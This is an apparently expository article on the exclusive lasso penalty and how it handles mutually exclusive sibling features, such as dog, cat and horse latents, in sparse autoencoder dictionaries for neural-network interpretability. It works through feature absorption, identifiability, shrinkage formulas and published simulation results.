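# The exclusive lasso and mutually exclusive sibling features in sparse dictionaries

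## Sibling features and why sparse dictionaries are not unique

The exclusive lasso, or elitist lasso, is a penalty for models whose coefficients come in groups. It is larger when two members of the same group are nonzero together, so a fitted model tends to put each group's weight on a single member. Interpretability researchers could use it when looking for the concepts a neural network represents, because some of these concepts seem to rule each other out. A word that names an animal normally names one species, so a "dog" feature and a "cat" feature should rarely be active on the same word. Adding the penalty may not lead to the right features, though, because many different sets of features can account for the same data perfectly in a sparse model.

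### Activations, dictionaries and codes

A language model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers at every layer. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation, written x. Image models do the same with patches of a picture. Much of the field assumes that concepts correspond to nearly perpendicular directions in the space of activations, and that only a few concepts are present at any one token. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) build a benchmark of artificial activations on these assumptions, reasoning that a method that fails when they hold exactly is unlikely to work on a real model.

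A dictionary is a set of directions for rebuilding activations, and each direction, taken at unit length, is an atom. The code z of an activation is the mostly zero list of coefficients that gives the amount of each atom:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_K d_K

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that learns the atoms and computes the codes. Its encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix and sets negative or small results to zero. Its decoder multiplies the code by the dictionary to approximate the activation. Training minimizes the squared reconstruction error plus λ times a penalty on the code. The simplest choice is the l1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest coefficients.

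Each coordinate of the code is called a latent. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) distinguishes latents from features, which are concepts the model itself represents. A latent may or may not track a feature, and most problems arise from mismatches between the two.

### The animal tokens

Suppose every token that names a species has the activation

x = p + α·r_i

where p is the direction common to all animal tokens, r_i is the direction peculiar to species i (dog, cat or horse), and α sets how large the species part is. Let p and the r's be perpendicular to one another and of length one, and let α be 0.75, which keeps the arithmetic clean. A few tokens, such as "animal" or "creature", name no species and have x = p.

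This model is simplified but roughly realistic. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports that the difference between a child concept and its parent (dog minus mammal, for example) is close to perpendicular to the parent. The cosine between child and parent averages about 0.72, which would put α near 0.96 in this model. The assumption that siblings are perpendicular to each other is less well supported, since their differences from the parent have a cosine of about −0.30 with each other. Some of this may be an effect of averaging. If the parent is the exact average of four children, equal-length differences from it have a mean cosine of −0.33 regardless of how the network represents them.

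*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) finds the same near-right angles in word vectors fitted only to co-occurrence statistics, so the angles do not show that the network computes with a separate "animal" variable.

### One set of activations, many dictionaries

Two atoms, p and r_dog, reconstruct the dog tokens exactly, with coefficients of 1 on p and 0.75 on r_dog.

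We can replace r_dog with an atom for the whole dog activation, 0.8·p + 0.6·r_dog, which also has length one. A coefficient of 1.25 on this atom alone gives p + 0.75·r_dog, so the reconstruction is again exact. The atom p stays in the dictionary to represent "animal" and "creature".

There is a continuous range between these two. Tilting the dog atom toward the parent by an amount t makes it point along t·p + 0.75·r_dog. With the tilted atom scaled to unit length, the dog token is exactly 1 − t times p plus √(t² + 0.75²) times the tilted atom.

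| Direction of the dog atom | Coefficient on p | Coefficient on dog atom | Nonzero coefficients | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r_dog (t = 0) | 1 | 0.75 | 2 | 1.75 |
| 0.5·p + 0.75·r_dog (t = 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.90 | 2 | 1.40 |
| p + 0.75·r_dog (t = 1) | 0 | 1.25 | 1 | 1.25 |

The same construction works for cat and horse. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because every row fits every dog token equally well. More generally, many pairs of dictionary and code give the same reconstruction, as Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) note in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*.

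The choice of row therefore depends on the penalty on the code, not on reconstruction. The l1 penalty, shown in the last column of the table, is lowest at t = 1, and so is the number of nonzero coefficients. Other penalties can rank the rows differently, depending on which atoms share a group. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues prove a version of this for one parent and one child, where reconstruction stays perfect at every degree of tilt while the l1 penalty falls steadily. They let the child atom grow longer as it tilts, whereas the table holds it to unit length, but the direction of the effect is the same.

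### Parents, siblings, and "at most one" against "exactly one"

Chanin and colleagues define one feature as the parent of another if it fires whenever the other fires. "Animal" is the parent of "dog" because every token about a dog is also about an animal. Siblings are features directly under the same parent.

The definition is slightly too broad. *Tree SAE* (2026) points out that a feature that fires very often will count as the parent of many unrelated features, and concludes that this kind of coverage is necessary but not sufficient for a parent-child relation.

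Siblings are mutually exclusive if at most one of them is active on any token, and exhaustive if at least one is active whenever the parent is. They need both properties for exactly one to be active whenever the parent is. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as the set of inputs it applies to. Exclusive siblings are then sets that don't overlap, and exhaustive siblings are sets that together cover the parent's set.

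Dog, cat and horse are mutually exclusive on the animal tokens but not exhaustive, because "creature" names no species and "giraffe" names one that isn't on the list. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also require only exclusivity in their benchmark. A child can fire only when its parent does, and if the random draw switches on several siblings, the generator keeps one at random and turns off the rest. The parent can also fire without any of its children.

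The tokens where the parent is alone turn out to be informative. Imagine removing them, so that every animal token names exactly one listed species. Then pick any vector v whatever, add it to the parent direction and subtract it from every species part:

x = (p + v) + (α·r_i − v)

The activations haven't changed, but the "animal" direction can now point almost anywhere. If we put the tokens with x = p back, an atom along p + v can reconstruct them on its own only if v lies along p. This fixes the parent direction, provided the parent atom is supposed to reconstruct those tokens by itself. It doesn't constrain the tilt in the table, because there v does lie along p.

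### Feature absorption

The last row of the table shows feature absorption, in which a child atom includes the parent's direction, so the parent latent doesn't fire when the child does. The "animal" latent then fires on "creature" but not on "dog", "cat" or "horse". Someone who looked only at the tokens where it fires would think it detects animals in general and miss that it doesn't fire on most of them.

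Chanin and colleagues show this happening in training. They made activations from four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and trained an SAE with four latents and an l1 penalty. When all four features fired independently, the SAE recovered them. When the second feature could fire only alongside the first, the first latent learned to fire only when the first feature was present without the second, and the second latent's atom became the sum of the two features' directions.

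They found the same pattern in an SAE trained on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. One latent looks like a detector for tokens that start with S, but it doesn't fire on "short". A latent specific to that word fires instead, and removing its component along the "starts with S" direction removes nearly all of its effect on the model's spelling of the word. This shows that the first-letter information has moved into the "short" latent rather than being lost.

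The table ignores that real features vary in strength. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary, the parent latent came back on at low values, which they call partial absorption. This variation narrows the range of exact dictionaries but doesn't reduce it to one. If the species part has a fixed size and the parent's strength never drops below some minimum, every tilt up to that minimum still reconstructs every input exactly.

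Feature splitting is closely related to absorption. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) describe a "punctuation mark" feature that splits into separate latents for commas, periods and question marks, leaving no general latent. In the animal example at t = 1, absorption occurs if some tokens carry the parent feature alone. The parent atom then survives but doesn't fire on tokens that also carry a child feature. If every token with the parent also carries a child, splitting occurs and the parent atom disappears.

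Papers use the word "absorption" differently. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same form of activation for fruit (apple, banana, pear), but defines absorption as the children collapsing into one shared parent direction, which is nearly the reverse. Its children also switch on independently, so a single activation can contain several of them.

### What it would take to identify the dictionary

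A dictionary is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine it up to reordering and rescaling of the atoms. Differences in order and scale are harmless; for example, it doesn't matter whether "dog" is latent 12 or latent 900.

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) give a criterion that researchers can check without knowing the true features. Independent training runs on unlimited data should produce nearly the same atoms and codes, up to order and sign. They require both because a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable codes, and they prove that for some dictionaries a second, different encoder always does equally well.

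Separate runs can agree without having found the true features, because they may all have absorbed "animal" in the same way, which an l1 penalty encourages. If they disagree, at least some of them are wrong. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) reports an average similarity of about 0.80 between matched atoms from separate runs of SAEs that keep the k largest coefficients, trained on language-model activations. On synthetic data, the same kind of SAE matched the true atoms at 0.97, against 0.63 for a standard one. But the active features in that data were a small random set, with no parents or siblings.

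Hierarchy violates a condition behind the usual guarantees. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two features always occur together, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. The animal case is a one-way version of this, because r_dog never appears without p. Nelson and colleagues require, among other conditions, that two independently drawn codes sometimes share a given atom and nothing else. With the atoms p and r_dog, two dog tokens always share both, so the condition fails. With the absorbed atoms, two dog tokens share only the dog atom, so the condition holds, even though this dictionary has the broken "animal" latent and a person would prefer the other one.

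Requiring dog, cat and horse to exclude each other does not by itself determine the dictionary uniquely, and neither does an l1 penalty or a group lasso, which switches whole groups on or off. Every row of the table meets this requirement, because each has exactly one species atom active on a dog token. If exclusivity helps, it must be because of the specific penalty the exclusive lasso puts on each code, or because of further facts about the data.

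It also matters whether the exclusivity is built into the estimator or is only a property of the data. In the standard configuration of *SynthSAEBench*, all siblings are mutually exclusive. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso train five kinds of SAE on this data, none of which has a rule about siblings, and none recovers the features perfectly. Sibling exclusivity can't account for all of the error, because the data also contain correlated and overlapping features and the SAEs have only a quarter as many latents as there are features.

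Mutual exclusivity can also be an assumption built into the estimator, whether or not it is true. A hard top-1 rule keeps only the largest coefficient in each group and sets the rest to zero, whatever the activation contains. In "the dog chased the cat until they were both tired", the activation at "they" may well carry information about both animals, and the rule would delete one of them. The exclusive lasso is softer because it penalizes using both latents together but still allows it. Under the hard rule, finding that the dog and cat latents never fire together is not evidence about the model, because the architecture guarantees it.

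## Choosing a penalty: what the exclusive lasso charges for

The exclusive lasso's extra penalty on two siblings in the same code depends on how strongly the two fire. The formula also has a side effect on groups where no member should fire, and this is the bigger problem for language-model features.

### Three formulas

Divide the latents into groups, one for each set of siblings: dog, cat and horse in one group, say, and red, green and blue in another. For a code z the three penalties are

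l1: Σᵢ |zᵢ|

group lasso: Σ_g √(Σ_{i in g} zᵢ²)

exclusive lasso: Σ_g (Σ_{i in g} |zᵢ|)²

The l1 penalty does not depend on the groups. The group lasso takes the Euclidean length of each group and adds the lengths. The exclusive lasso adds the absolute values within each group, squares each group's total, and adds the squares.

Multiplying out the square for a group with two members gives

(|z_dog| + |z_cat|)² = z_dog² + z_cat² + 2|z_dog||z_cat|

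The squared terms are the penalty of ridge regression, an older method that shrinks coefficients without setting them to zero. The cross term is zero unless both siblings are active, and it makes the penalty for activating one depend on the size of the other. Raising any member of a group increases the penalty at a rate of twice the group's current total. If the dog latent is at 0.75, raising the cat latent from zero initially increases the penalty at a rate of 1.5 per unit. If the dog latent is also zero, the initial rate is zero. Under l1 the rate is 1 per unit in both cases.

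Members of a group compete in the sense that cat can enter a code that already contains dog only if it improves the reconstruction enough to offset the higher penalty. Campbell and Allen (2017) derive the exact condition in *Within group variable selection through the Exclusive Lasso*. All active members of a group must be equally correlated with the residual, the part of the data that the model has not yet explained, and an inactive member stays inactive until its correlation reaches that level.

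### What the penalties cost

| Code | l1 | Group lasso | Exclusive lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group, (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One group, (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Two unit coefficients in one group | 2 | 1.41 | 4 |
| Two unit coefficients in two groups | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The first two rows show that the exclusive lasso gives the same penalty whether a coefficient of 1 is left whole or split evenly between two siblings. This may surprise anyone who has read that it concentrates a group's weight on one member. The group lasso is worse here because splitting the coefficient lowers its penalty. In the third row, it also penalizes two full-strength siblings less than the sum of their separate penalties, so it suits features that ought to fire together.

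The exclusive lasso differs from l1 only in the third row. Two latents at full strength incur a penalty of 4 if they are siblings and 2 if they belong to different groups, whereas under l1 the penalty is 2 either way. The extra penalty for siblings is the cross term, so it shrinks quickly as the latents weaken. For two siblings at 0.1 each, it is only 0.02, so a token on which dog and cat are both faintly active is barely penalized. However, a single latent at strength 2 also incurs a penalty of 4, so the exclusive lasso does not distinguish a token that activates dog at strength 2 from one that activates dog and cat at strength 1 each.

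A convex penalty that treats siblings alike can't penalize an even split between two siblings more than it penalizes putting the same total on one of them. The value of a convex penalty halfway between two codes is never more than the average of its values at those codes. The code (0.5, 0.5) lies halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have equal penalties if the siblings are interchangeable, so its penalty can't exceed theirs. The exclusive lasso and l1 both reach this limit, giving all three codes the same penalty. Researchers accept the limit because, with a fixed dictionary, a convex penalty leaves no false minima for the fitting procedure to get stuck in.

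Fitted codes still tend to be sparse within a group, for the same reason they are with l1. Campbell and Allen picture the region of codes whose penalty is at most a fixed amount. Within one group, this region is a diamond with its corners on the axes, where only one member is active, and the best-fitting code often lands on a corner. Across groups, the region is a circle, which has no corners.

### Why a group almost never goes silent

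The penalty has no corner where a whole group is zero. Raising one member of such a group to z adds a penalty of z², which is flat near zero, so a coefficient of 0.01 adds only 0.0001. For small z, the improvement in reconstruction is proportional to z, so it exceeds the penalty when z is close enough to zero. If any atom in the group has even a slight correlation with the residual, the best code uses it.

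With only one latent in a group, the exclusive lasso shrinks a nonzero value but doesn't set it to zero. Suppose the activation contains an amount a of the latent's atom, and we minimize (a − z)² + λz². The minimum is at z = a/(1 + λ), which is zero only when a is zero. If a = 0.05, which could easily be noise, z is 0.033 with λ = 0.5 and about 0.0005 with λ = 100. An l1 penalty with λ = 0.5 sets z to zero for any a up to 0.25.

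Campbell and Allen show the same thing in a small simulation with 30 variables in five groups, where only one variable in each group matters. As they raise λ, the exclusive lasso drops variables until each group has one left, and the coefficients of those five never reach zero. The ordinary lasso (regression with an l1 penalty) eventually drops every variable. It also chooses poorly before then, because the first five variables it selects come from only three of the groups.

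This behaviour is wrong for species latents. Dog, cat and horse should all be inactive on nearly every token, including commas and "the", but an exclusive lasso with no other term would leave at least one of them slightly active almost everywhere. A dictionary with 1,000 sibling groups would have at least 1,000 active latents on a typical token, most of them fitting noise. A researcher could remove the small values with a cutoff afterwards, but part of the sparsity credited to the penalty would then come from the cutoff.

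### What the penalty was designed for

Researchers developed the exclusive lasso for problems where this was harmless or even welcome. Kowalski and Torrésani (2009) introduced it in signal processing as the "elitist lasso" in *Sparsity and persistence*. They wanted to rebuild an audio signal from known atoms, each tied to a moment and a frequency, and they grouped the coefficients along either the time or the frequency axis. Unlike the group lasso, the elitist lasso removes most members of a group and keeps those that stand out, and they note that at least one always survives. Their problem is the closest of the early ones to computing a code, because the penalty acts on the coefficients of a signal in a dictionary.

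The name "exclusive lasso" comes from *Exclusive Lasso for Multi-task Feature Selection* (Zhou, Jin and Hoi, 2010), which applied the penalty to sorting documents into categories. Each group holds one word's weights across all the categories, so a large weight for one category raises the penalty on weight for the others. The researcher fits these classifier weights once for a whole collection of documents, whereas a sparse dictionary needs a new code for every token. A small extra weight on a word does no harm in the classifier, but a species latent that is always slightly active is a problem in the dictionary.

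Campbell and Allen needed at least one member of every group to be selected. They applied the penalty to measurements from nuclear magnetic resonance, a technique that identifies molecules by their characteristic signals. A molecule's signal can shift position, so they gave each molecule a group of candidate positions. Every molecule with a group was in the sample, so selecting nothing from a group would have been an error.

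Kong, Fujimaki and colleagues (2014), in *Exclusive Feature Learning on Arbitrary Structures via ℓ1,2-norm*, extended the penalty to groups that overlap. Their opening illustration has seven coefficients in three groups. The group lasso switches off one group completely and keeps all five coefficients in the other two, while the exclusive lasso keeps exactly one in each. Overlapping groups are useful when exclusivity holds between particular pairs and doesn't divide the features neatly into sets. But if a latent belongs to two groups, the penalty counts its square twice, even when it fires alone.

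One of Kong and colleagues' synthetic tests also shows that the exclusive lasso discourages variables in the same group from being active together but does not forbid it. Each group contains two variables that truly matter and a third that is roughly the average of those two. They report that the exclusive lasso, combined with an l1 term, predicted better than l1 alone and recovered the true variables exactly. If so, it kept two active variables in each group, despite the penalty, because both were needed to fit the data. The penalty can therefore preserve real co-occurrence, which also means it does not guarantee one sibling per token.

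### Letting a group be silent

The l1 term in that test is the simplest remedy for the flatness at zero. The combined penalty is

α Σᵢ |zᵢ| + β Σ_g (Σ_{i in g} |zᵢ|)²

The first term adds α per unit of the coefficient, however small the coefficient is, so a latent is active only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than the penalty it adds, even when its siblings are inactive. In the single-latent example with α = 0.2 and β = 0.5, the solution becomes z = (a − 0.1)/1.5 when a is above 0.1, and zero otherwise. The noise value of 0.05 now gives z = 0. A real dog component of 0.75 gives z = 0.43, compared with 0.5 without the l1 term, so adding this term increases the shrinkage.

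This mixture has two settings. α mostly determines how much evidence it takes for a latent to fire at all, and β determines how much more it takes when a sibling is already active. A comparison with plain l1 has to account for the second setting, since some of any improvement may come simply from having more to tune.

Requiring the coefficients to be zero or positive, as most SAEs already do, also allows a whole group to stay off. This happens when every atom in the group has a zero or negative correlation with the residual, because no positive coefficient can then reduce the error. But the requirement is a weak remedy by itself. Suppose the atoms are perpendicular and a comma's activation contains only noise along them, as likely to be negative as positive. All three species atoms then have negative correlations one time in eight. For a group of ten, this happens about one time in a thousand.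 On the remaining tokens, some latent fires on noise. The requirement works much better with an l1 term, or with an encoder that also sets small positive values to zero.

Bayram's *Sparsity Within and Across Overlapping Groups* keeps the cross terms and drops the squares. The penalty is the l1 sum plus a multiple of |zᵢ||zⱼ| for each pair of siblings. With a multiple of 2, it is 1 for the code (1, 0) and 1.5 for (0.5, 0.5), so it rewards concentration. Two unit coefficients still give a penalty of 4 in one group and 2 in two. A latent that fires alone adds only its l1 term, however strong it is, so one very strong latent no longer gets the same penalty as two ordinary siblings. The penalty isn't convex, as the argument about the even split requires. Bayram shows that when the fitting problem just compares a code with a noisy copy of itself, it still has a single best solution, provided the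 cross terms aren't weighted too heavily.

Bayram's experiment suggests that poorly chosen groups can hurt more than the penalty helps. Bayram used each penalty to clean up an echoing, noisy violin recording. Plain l1 reached a signal-to-noise ratio of 7.75 decibels (higher is better). The cross-term penalty reached only 5.76 with fixed blocks of neighbouring frequencies, and 7.80 with overlapping groups. The fixed blocks were chosen without regard to where the violin's harmonics lay. The comparison is loose, because Bayram tuned only the weight on l1 and meant the experiment to show how the penalties differ in character, but a 2-decibel loss is large next to a gain of 0.05.

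The sparse group lasso adds an l1 term to the group lasso. It can also set a whole group to zero, but Bayram notes that it favours a few active groups with several active members in each. That makes it unsuitable for mutually exclusive siblings.

### Which rule the penalty relaxes

Papers often justify the exclusive lasso as the tightest convex relaxation of a one-per-group rule. The result comes from *Convex Relaxation for Combinatorial Penalties* (Obozinski and Bach, 2012), and later descriptions of it give different versions of the rule.

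Obozinski and Bach assign a penalty to each possible set of active coefficients and combine it with a measure of the coefficients' size. Since searching over sets is intractable, they look for the largest convex function that never exceeds this combined penalty and that doubles when every coefficient doubles. The result is l1 if the set penalty is the number of active coefficients, and the group lasso if it is the number of groups with an active member.

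The set function behind the exclusive lasso assigns 0 to the empty set, 1 to any other set with at most one active member per group, and infinity to any set with more than one in some group. A group may therefore have no active members. When size is measured by Euclidean length, the relaxation of this function is the square root of the exclusive lasso penalty.

In a draft of their paper with the same title, Campbell and Allen (2015) describe the result as a relaxation of "exactly one" per group, while the abstracts of both versions use the phrase "at least one". The fitted model selects at least one per group. Campbell and Allen usually see exactly one when λ is large, though they state in their 2017 paper that this isn't guaranteed. The rule that Obozinski and Bach relaxed is different from both of these.

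The rule permits silent groups, but the penalty it leads to hardly ever produces them, because once anything is active, silencing another group does not lower the value the rule assigns. That value is 1 for a set with one active member, and also 1 for a set with one active member in every group. The square root behaves similarly. It has a corner where the whole code is zero, but once one group is active, it is flat at zero for all the others.

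The relaxation also no longer forbids siblings from being active together. Obozinski and Bach show that the penalty it keeps for a set is the smallest total penalty of permitted sets that cover it, where fractions of sets are allowed. No permitted set contains both dog and cat, so covering them takes two sets and the penalty is 2. Dog and red can share one permitted set, so their penalty is 1. The relaxation therefore penalizes the largest number of active members in any one group, which is how Obozinski (2018) lists the penalty in *Unified perspective on convex structured sparsity*.

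Species latents need a stricter rule that allows few active latents overall and at most one per group. *Combinatorial Penalties* (El Halabi, Bach and Cevher, 2017) shows that the same kind of relaxation turns this rule into plain l1, which ignores the groups. The covering argument explains why. Each permitted set now adds a penalty equal to the number of latents in it, so dog with cat has a penalty of 2, and so does dog with red. Mixing some l1 into the exclusive lasso may still be a sensible choice, but this theory doesn't single it out as the best one.

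El Halabi and colleagues find that the penalty can preserve the group rule if it no longer has to double when the code doubles. When coefficients can't exceed 1 and the groups don't overlap, one version of their formula reduces to the l1 penalty plus a cap of 1 on each group's total. Dog and cat then can't both be at full strength, as the rule requires. But setting the cap requires knowing what full strength is, and features vary in strength from token to token. The cap would allow a dog latent at 0.4 and a cat latent at 0.6 to be active together.

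## Finding the active sibling when the dictionary is known

If the dictionary is already correct, the only remaining task is to compute the code of an activation. Most of the theory and experiments on the exclusive lasso concern this easier problem, in which the atoms are fixed and the fit is convex. The penalty can still select the wrong sibling, and it always shrinks the one it selects.

### The shrinkage step

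Take one group of siblings whose atoms are perpendicular and of length one. Let vᵢ be the correlation (here, the dot product) between the activation and atom i, which would be the coefficient if there were no penalty. The exclusive lasso minimizes

½ Σᵢ (vᵢ − zᵢ)² + (λ/2)(Σᵢ |zᵢ|)²

Assume every vᵢ is positive. (A negative vᵢ can be handled by flipping its sign, applying the step and flipping the sign of the result.) Let S be the sum of the coefficients at the solution. As an active coefficient zᵢ increases, the error term falls at a rate of vᵢ − zᵢ and the penalty rises at a rate of λS. These rates are equal at the minimum, so zᵢ = vᵢ − λS. For an inactive sibling, vᵢ is at most λS. The solution therefore subtracts the same threshold, λS, from every vᵢ and sets any negative results to zero.

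The threshold depends on S, which isn't known in advance, but the number of survivors determines it. If m siblings survive, adding up their equations gives S = (sum of the m largest v's) − mλS, so

threshold = λ/(1 + λm) × (sum of the m largest v's)

The procedure for finding m sorts the v's by size and adds siblings one at a time, recomputing the threshold, until the next sibling's v would fall at or below the threshold. Kowalski and Torrésani give this solution for perpendicular atoms. Huang and Liu (2015) prove in *Exclusive Sparsity Norm Minimization with Random Groups via Cone Projection* that the procedure is exact.

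Suppose the correlations are 3 for dog, 2 for cat and 0.5 for horse. With λ = 1, dog alone gives a threshold of 1.5. Cat's correlation is above that, so cat becomes active too and the threshold rises to 5/3, or about 1.67. Cat is still above the new threshold and horse is below it, so the code is (1.33, 0.33, 0). With λ = 2, dog alone gives a threshold of 2. Cat's correlation only equals the threshold, so cat stays at zero and the code is (1, 0, 0).

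This example is a useful check on an implementation, because published formulas differ. *Hyperspectral Image Unmixing with Endmember Bundles and Group Sparsity Inducing Mixed Norms* (Drumetz, Meyer and colleagues, 2018) gives a threshold of λ/(1 + λ) times the sum of the whole group, not just of the entries that stay nonzero. With λ = 1 that threshold is 2.75, and the code becomes (0.25, 0, 0). For correlations of (3, 2, 2) it would set the whole group to zero, which the exact step never does. Campbell and Allen define the shrinkage problem at one point without the ½ on the penalty, though their update corresponds to the version with the ½. Code that follows that definition in effect uses twice the intended λ.

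Adding an l1 term allows all the coefficients in a group to be zero. Kong and colleagues show that the combined step is equivalent to two steps in sequence. If the l1 term is α Σᵢ |zᵢ|, the first step subtracts α from every correlation and sets negative results to zero, and the second applies the exclusive step to the result. With α = 0.5 and λ = 2, the example becomes (2.5, 1.5, 0) after the first step and (0.83, 0, 0) after the second.

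### The price of a single winner

Cat's coefficient is zero only if its correlation is at most λ/(1 + λ) times dog's. Dog is then the only active sibling, with a coefficient of v_dog/(1 + λ). If the two correlations are close, removing cat requires a large λ, which also shrinks dog's coefficient heavily.

| Runner-up as a share of the winner | Smallest λ that removes it | What is left of the winner |
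|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 67% | 2 | 33% |
| 80% | 4 | 20% |
| 90% | 9 | 10% |

At the smallest λ that removes the runner-up, the winner's coefficient equals the difference between the two correlations. If λ is the same for every token, the winner also shrinks on tokens with no close competitor. For example, at λ = 9, a dog latent whose siblings are all near zero shrinks to a tenth of its proper size.

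When two siblings correlate equally with the data, no λ sets only one of them to zero. Campbell and Allen give the example of two perpendicular variables that both have a correlation of 1 with the data. Each gets a coefficient of 1/(1 + 2λ), so both stay active however large λ becomes. They therefore don't guarantee one active member per group, though they expect such cases to be rare in practice. Exact ties probably are rare, but near-ties cause almost the same trouble. If one variable in the example had 99% of the other's correlation, setting it to zero would take a λ of 99, which would shrink the other to 1% of its unpenalized size.

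### Refitting, or a hard rule

The usual remedy for shrinkage is to use the penalty only to choose which latents are active, then refit the coefficients by ordinary least squares on the chosen atoms. In the example with λ = 2, refitting turns (1, 0, 0) into (3, 0, 0).

Refitting can't correct a wrong choice of sibling, and it restores noise along with signal. If a comma has a noise correlation of 0.05 with the dog atom alone, the exclusive lasso shrinks that value but doesn't remove it, and refitting restores it in full. The l1 term or a cutoff has to remove such values before the refit.

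A hard top-1 rule also gives (3, 0, 0), with no λ to choose and no shrinkage to undo. For perpendicular atoms, it gives the same code as the exclusive lasso with refitting whenever λ is large enough to leave only one sibling nonzero. The two methods can differ when the siblings' correlations are close. If cat's correlation is 2.7 instead of 2, the exclusive lasso with λ = 2 keeps both siblings, at 0.72 and 0.42, while the top-1 rule keeps dog and sets cat to zero. A tiny change in the activation can also flip the top-1 code from all dog to all cat, whereas the exclusive lasso's coefficients change gradually. Refitting loses some of this smoothness, because a sibling with a barely nonzero coefficient jumps to its full value.

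### Why one group is not enough

With a single group, the exclusive lasso is the ordinary lasso with a different λ. When the atoms are perpendicular, both subtract one threshold from every coefficient, and the thresholds are equal if the lasso's l1 weight is λS. The equivalence also holds when the atoms aren't perpendicular. Gregoratti, Mestre and Buelga (2021) note in *Exclusive Group Lasso for Structured Variable Selection* that the squared and unsquared penalties give equivalent problems once λ is adjusted, and for one group the unsquared penalty is the l1 norm.

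The adjustment depends on the activation because S does. Doubling an activation doubles its exclusive-lasso code and leaves the same siblings active. A fixed l1 weight instead leaves more siblings active on tokens with large activations and fewer on tokens with small ones. The two penalties therefore behave differently over many tokens with one shared λ. But for any one token, every code that a single-group exclusive lasso can produce is one the lasso can also produce with some l1 weight.

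With several groups, the exclusive lasso can remove a strong sibling and keep a much weaker latent from another group, because each group has its own threshold, equal to λ times that group's total. Suppose the example also has a colour group, with correlations of 0.6 for red and 0.1 for green. At λ = 2, the threshold is 2 for species and 0.4 for colour, so dog keeps a coefficient of 1 and red keeps 0.2. The ordinary lasso cannot do this because it applies one threshold to every latent, and a threshold high enough to remove cat, at least 2, also removes red.

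### When the atoms overlap

One round of shrinkage is enough only if the atoms are perpendicular. In the animal example, each absorbed species atom includes the parent direction. With the parent atom left out for simplicity, a dog token's activation has a correlation of 1.25 with the dog atom and 0.8 with the cat atom, the latter only because both atoms contain "animal". A single shrinkage step with λ = 1 leaves both atoms active, with coefficients of 0.57 for dog and 0.12 for cat.

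The true minimum has dog at 0.625 and cat at zero. Once the dog atom is in the code, it accounts for part of the cat atom's correlation with the input. The cat atom's correlation with the residual is then 0.64 times the dog atom's, so cat stays inactive for every positive λ. Finding this solution takes a loop that updates the code and recomputes the residual.

Proximal methods use the simplest loop. Each round moves the code slightly in the direction that reduces the reconstruction error, then applies the exact shrinkage step to every group. Huang and Liu add a standard acceleration that combines successive codes, so that the gap to the best objective value shrinks in proportion to 1/k² after k rounds. They obtain the same rate for overlapping groups by splitting each coefficient into a positive and a negative part.

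Campbell and Allen use coordinate descent for the shrinkage step, adjusting one coefficient at a time while holding the others fixed. Each update subtracts λ times the total of the other siblings and divides the result by 1 + λ. They prove that this converges and recommend running the groups in parallel. Sorting gives the exact answer directly, so their inner loop offers little benefit when the groups don't overlap.

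Kong and colleagues instead replace the penalty with a weighted sum of squares, solve that easier problem, update the weights and repeat. The weight on a coefficient is the total size of the coefficients in its group divided by its own size, so it becomes infinite as the coefficient reaches zero. To prevent this, they add a small constant, which slightly changes the problem being solved. They first claimed "global" convergence, but claimed only convergence in a later version of the paper. Huang and Liu object that the method may converge to a point that isn't the best solution.

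Newton-type methods use the curvature of the problem to take fewer steps, each requiring more computation. Gregoratti and colleagues cite one that Lin and colleagues published in 2019 for a weighted exclusive lasso. Such a method suits one large regression. Computing codes means solving millions of small problems that share a dictionary, and the proximal loop is probably a better fit because it needs only matrix multiplications and a sort within each group. Gregoratti and colleagues also propose an active-set method, which starts from an all-zero code and adds variables until the optimality conditions hold. It is fastest when the solution has few nonzero entries, but without an l1 term, an exclusive lasso solution has at least about one nonzero entry per group.

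### Does the penalty pick the right member?

The most direct evidence comes from Campbell and Allen's regressions, where the columns of the data matrix correspond to atoms and the measured response to the activation. Under their optimality conditions, all active members of a group have the same absolute correlation with the residual, equal to λ times the group's total absolute coefficient. If only one member per group is active, the estimate is a ridge regression on those active members.

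Their simulation had only 20 observations of 30 variables in five groups. They chose correlations that violate the condition under which the lasso reliably finds the true variables. This condition limits how closely the true variables can together imitate a false one. The measure must be below 1, and here it was 2.6. A single run on data this hard for the lasso is weak evidence of how often the exclusive lasso does better.

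In their larger, more informative simulations, Campbell and Allen generated 100 observations of 100 variables in five equal groups, with one true variable in each group, and varied the correlation within and between groups. Every method chose exactly five variables, and the table gives the average number of these that were true variables.

| Method | High within, high between | High within, medium between | Medium within, medium between |
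|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 2.16 | 3.70 | 4.60 |
| Most correlated variable in each group | 1.50 | 4.02 | 4.20 |
| Exclusive lasso with a large λ | 2.18 | 3.86 | 4.72 |
| Lasso, then the largest in each group | 1.76 | 4.06 | 4.72 |
| Exclusive lasso with a tuned λ, then the largest in each group | 3.76 | 4.48 | 4.94 |

Raising λ until only one feature per group stayed active worked barely better than the lasso, which ignores the groups. The combination in the last row clearly worked best. It chooses λ by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that balances fit against model complexity, and then keeps only the largest coefficient in each group.

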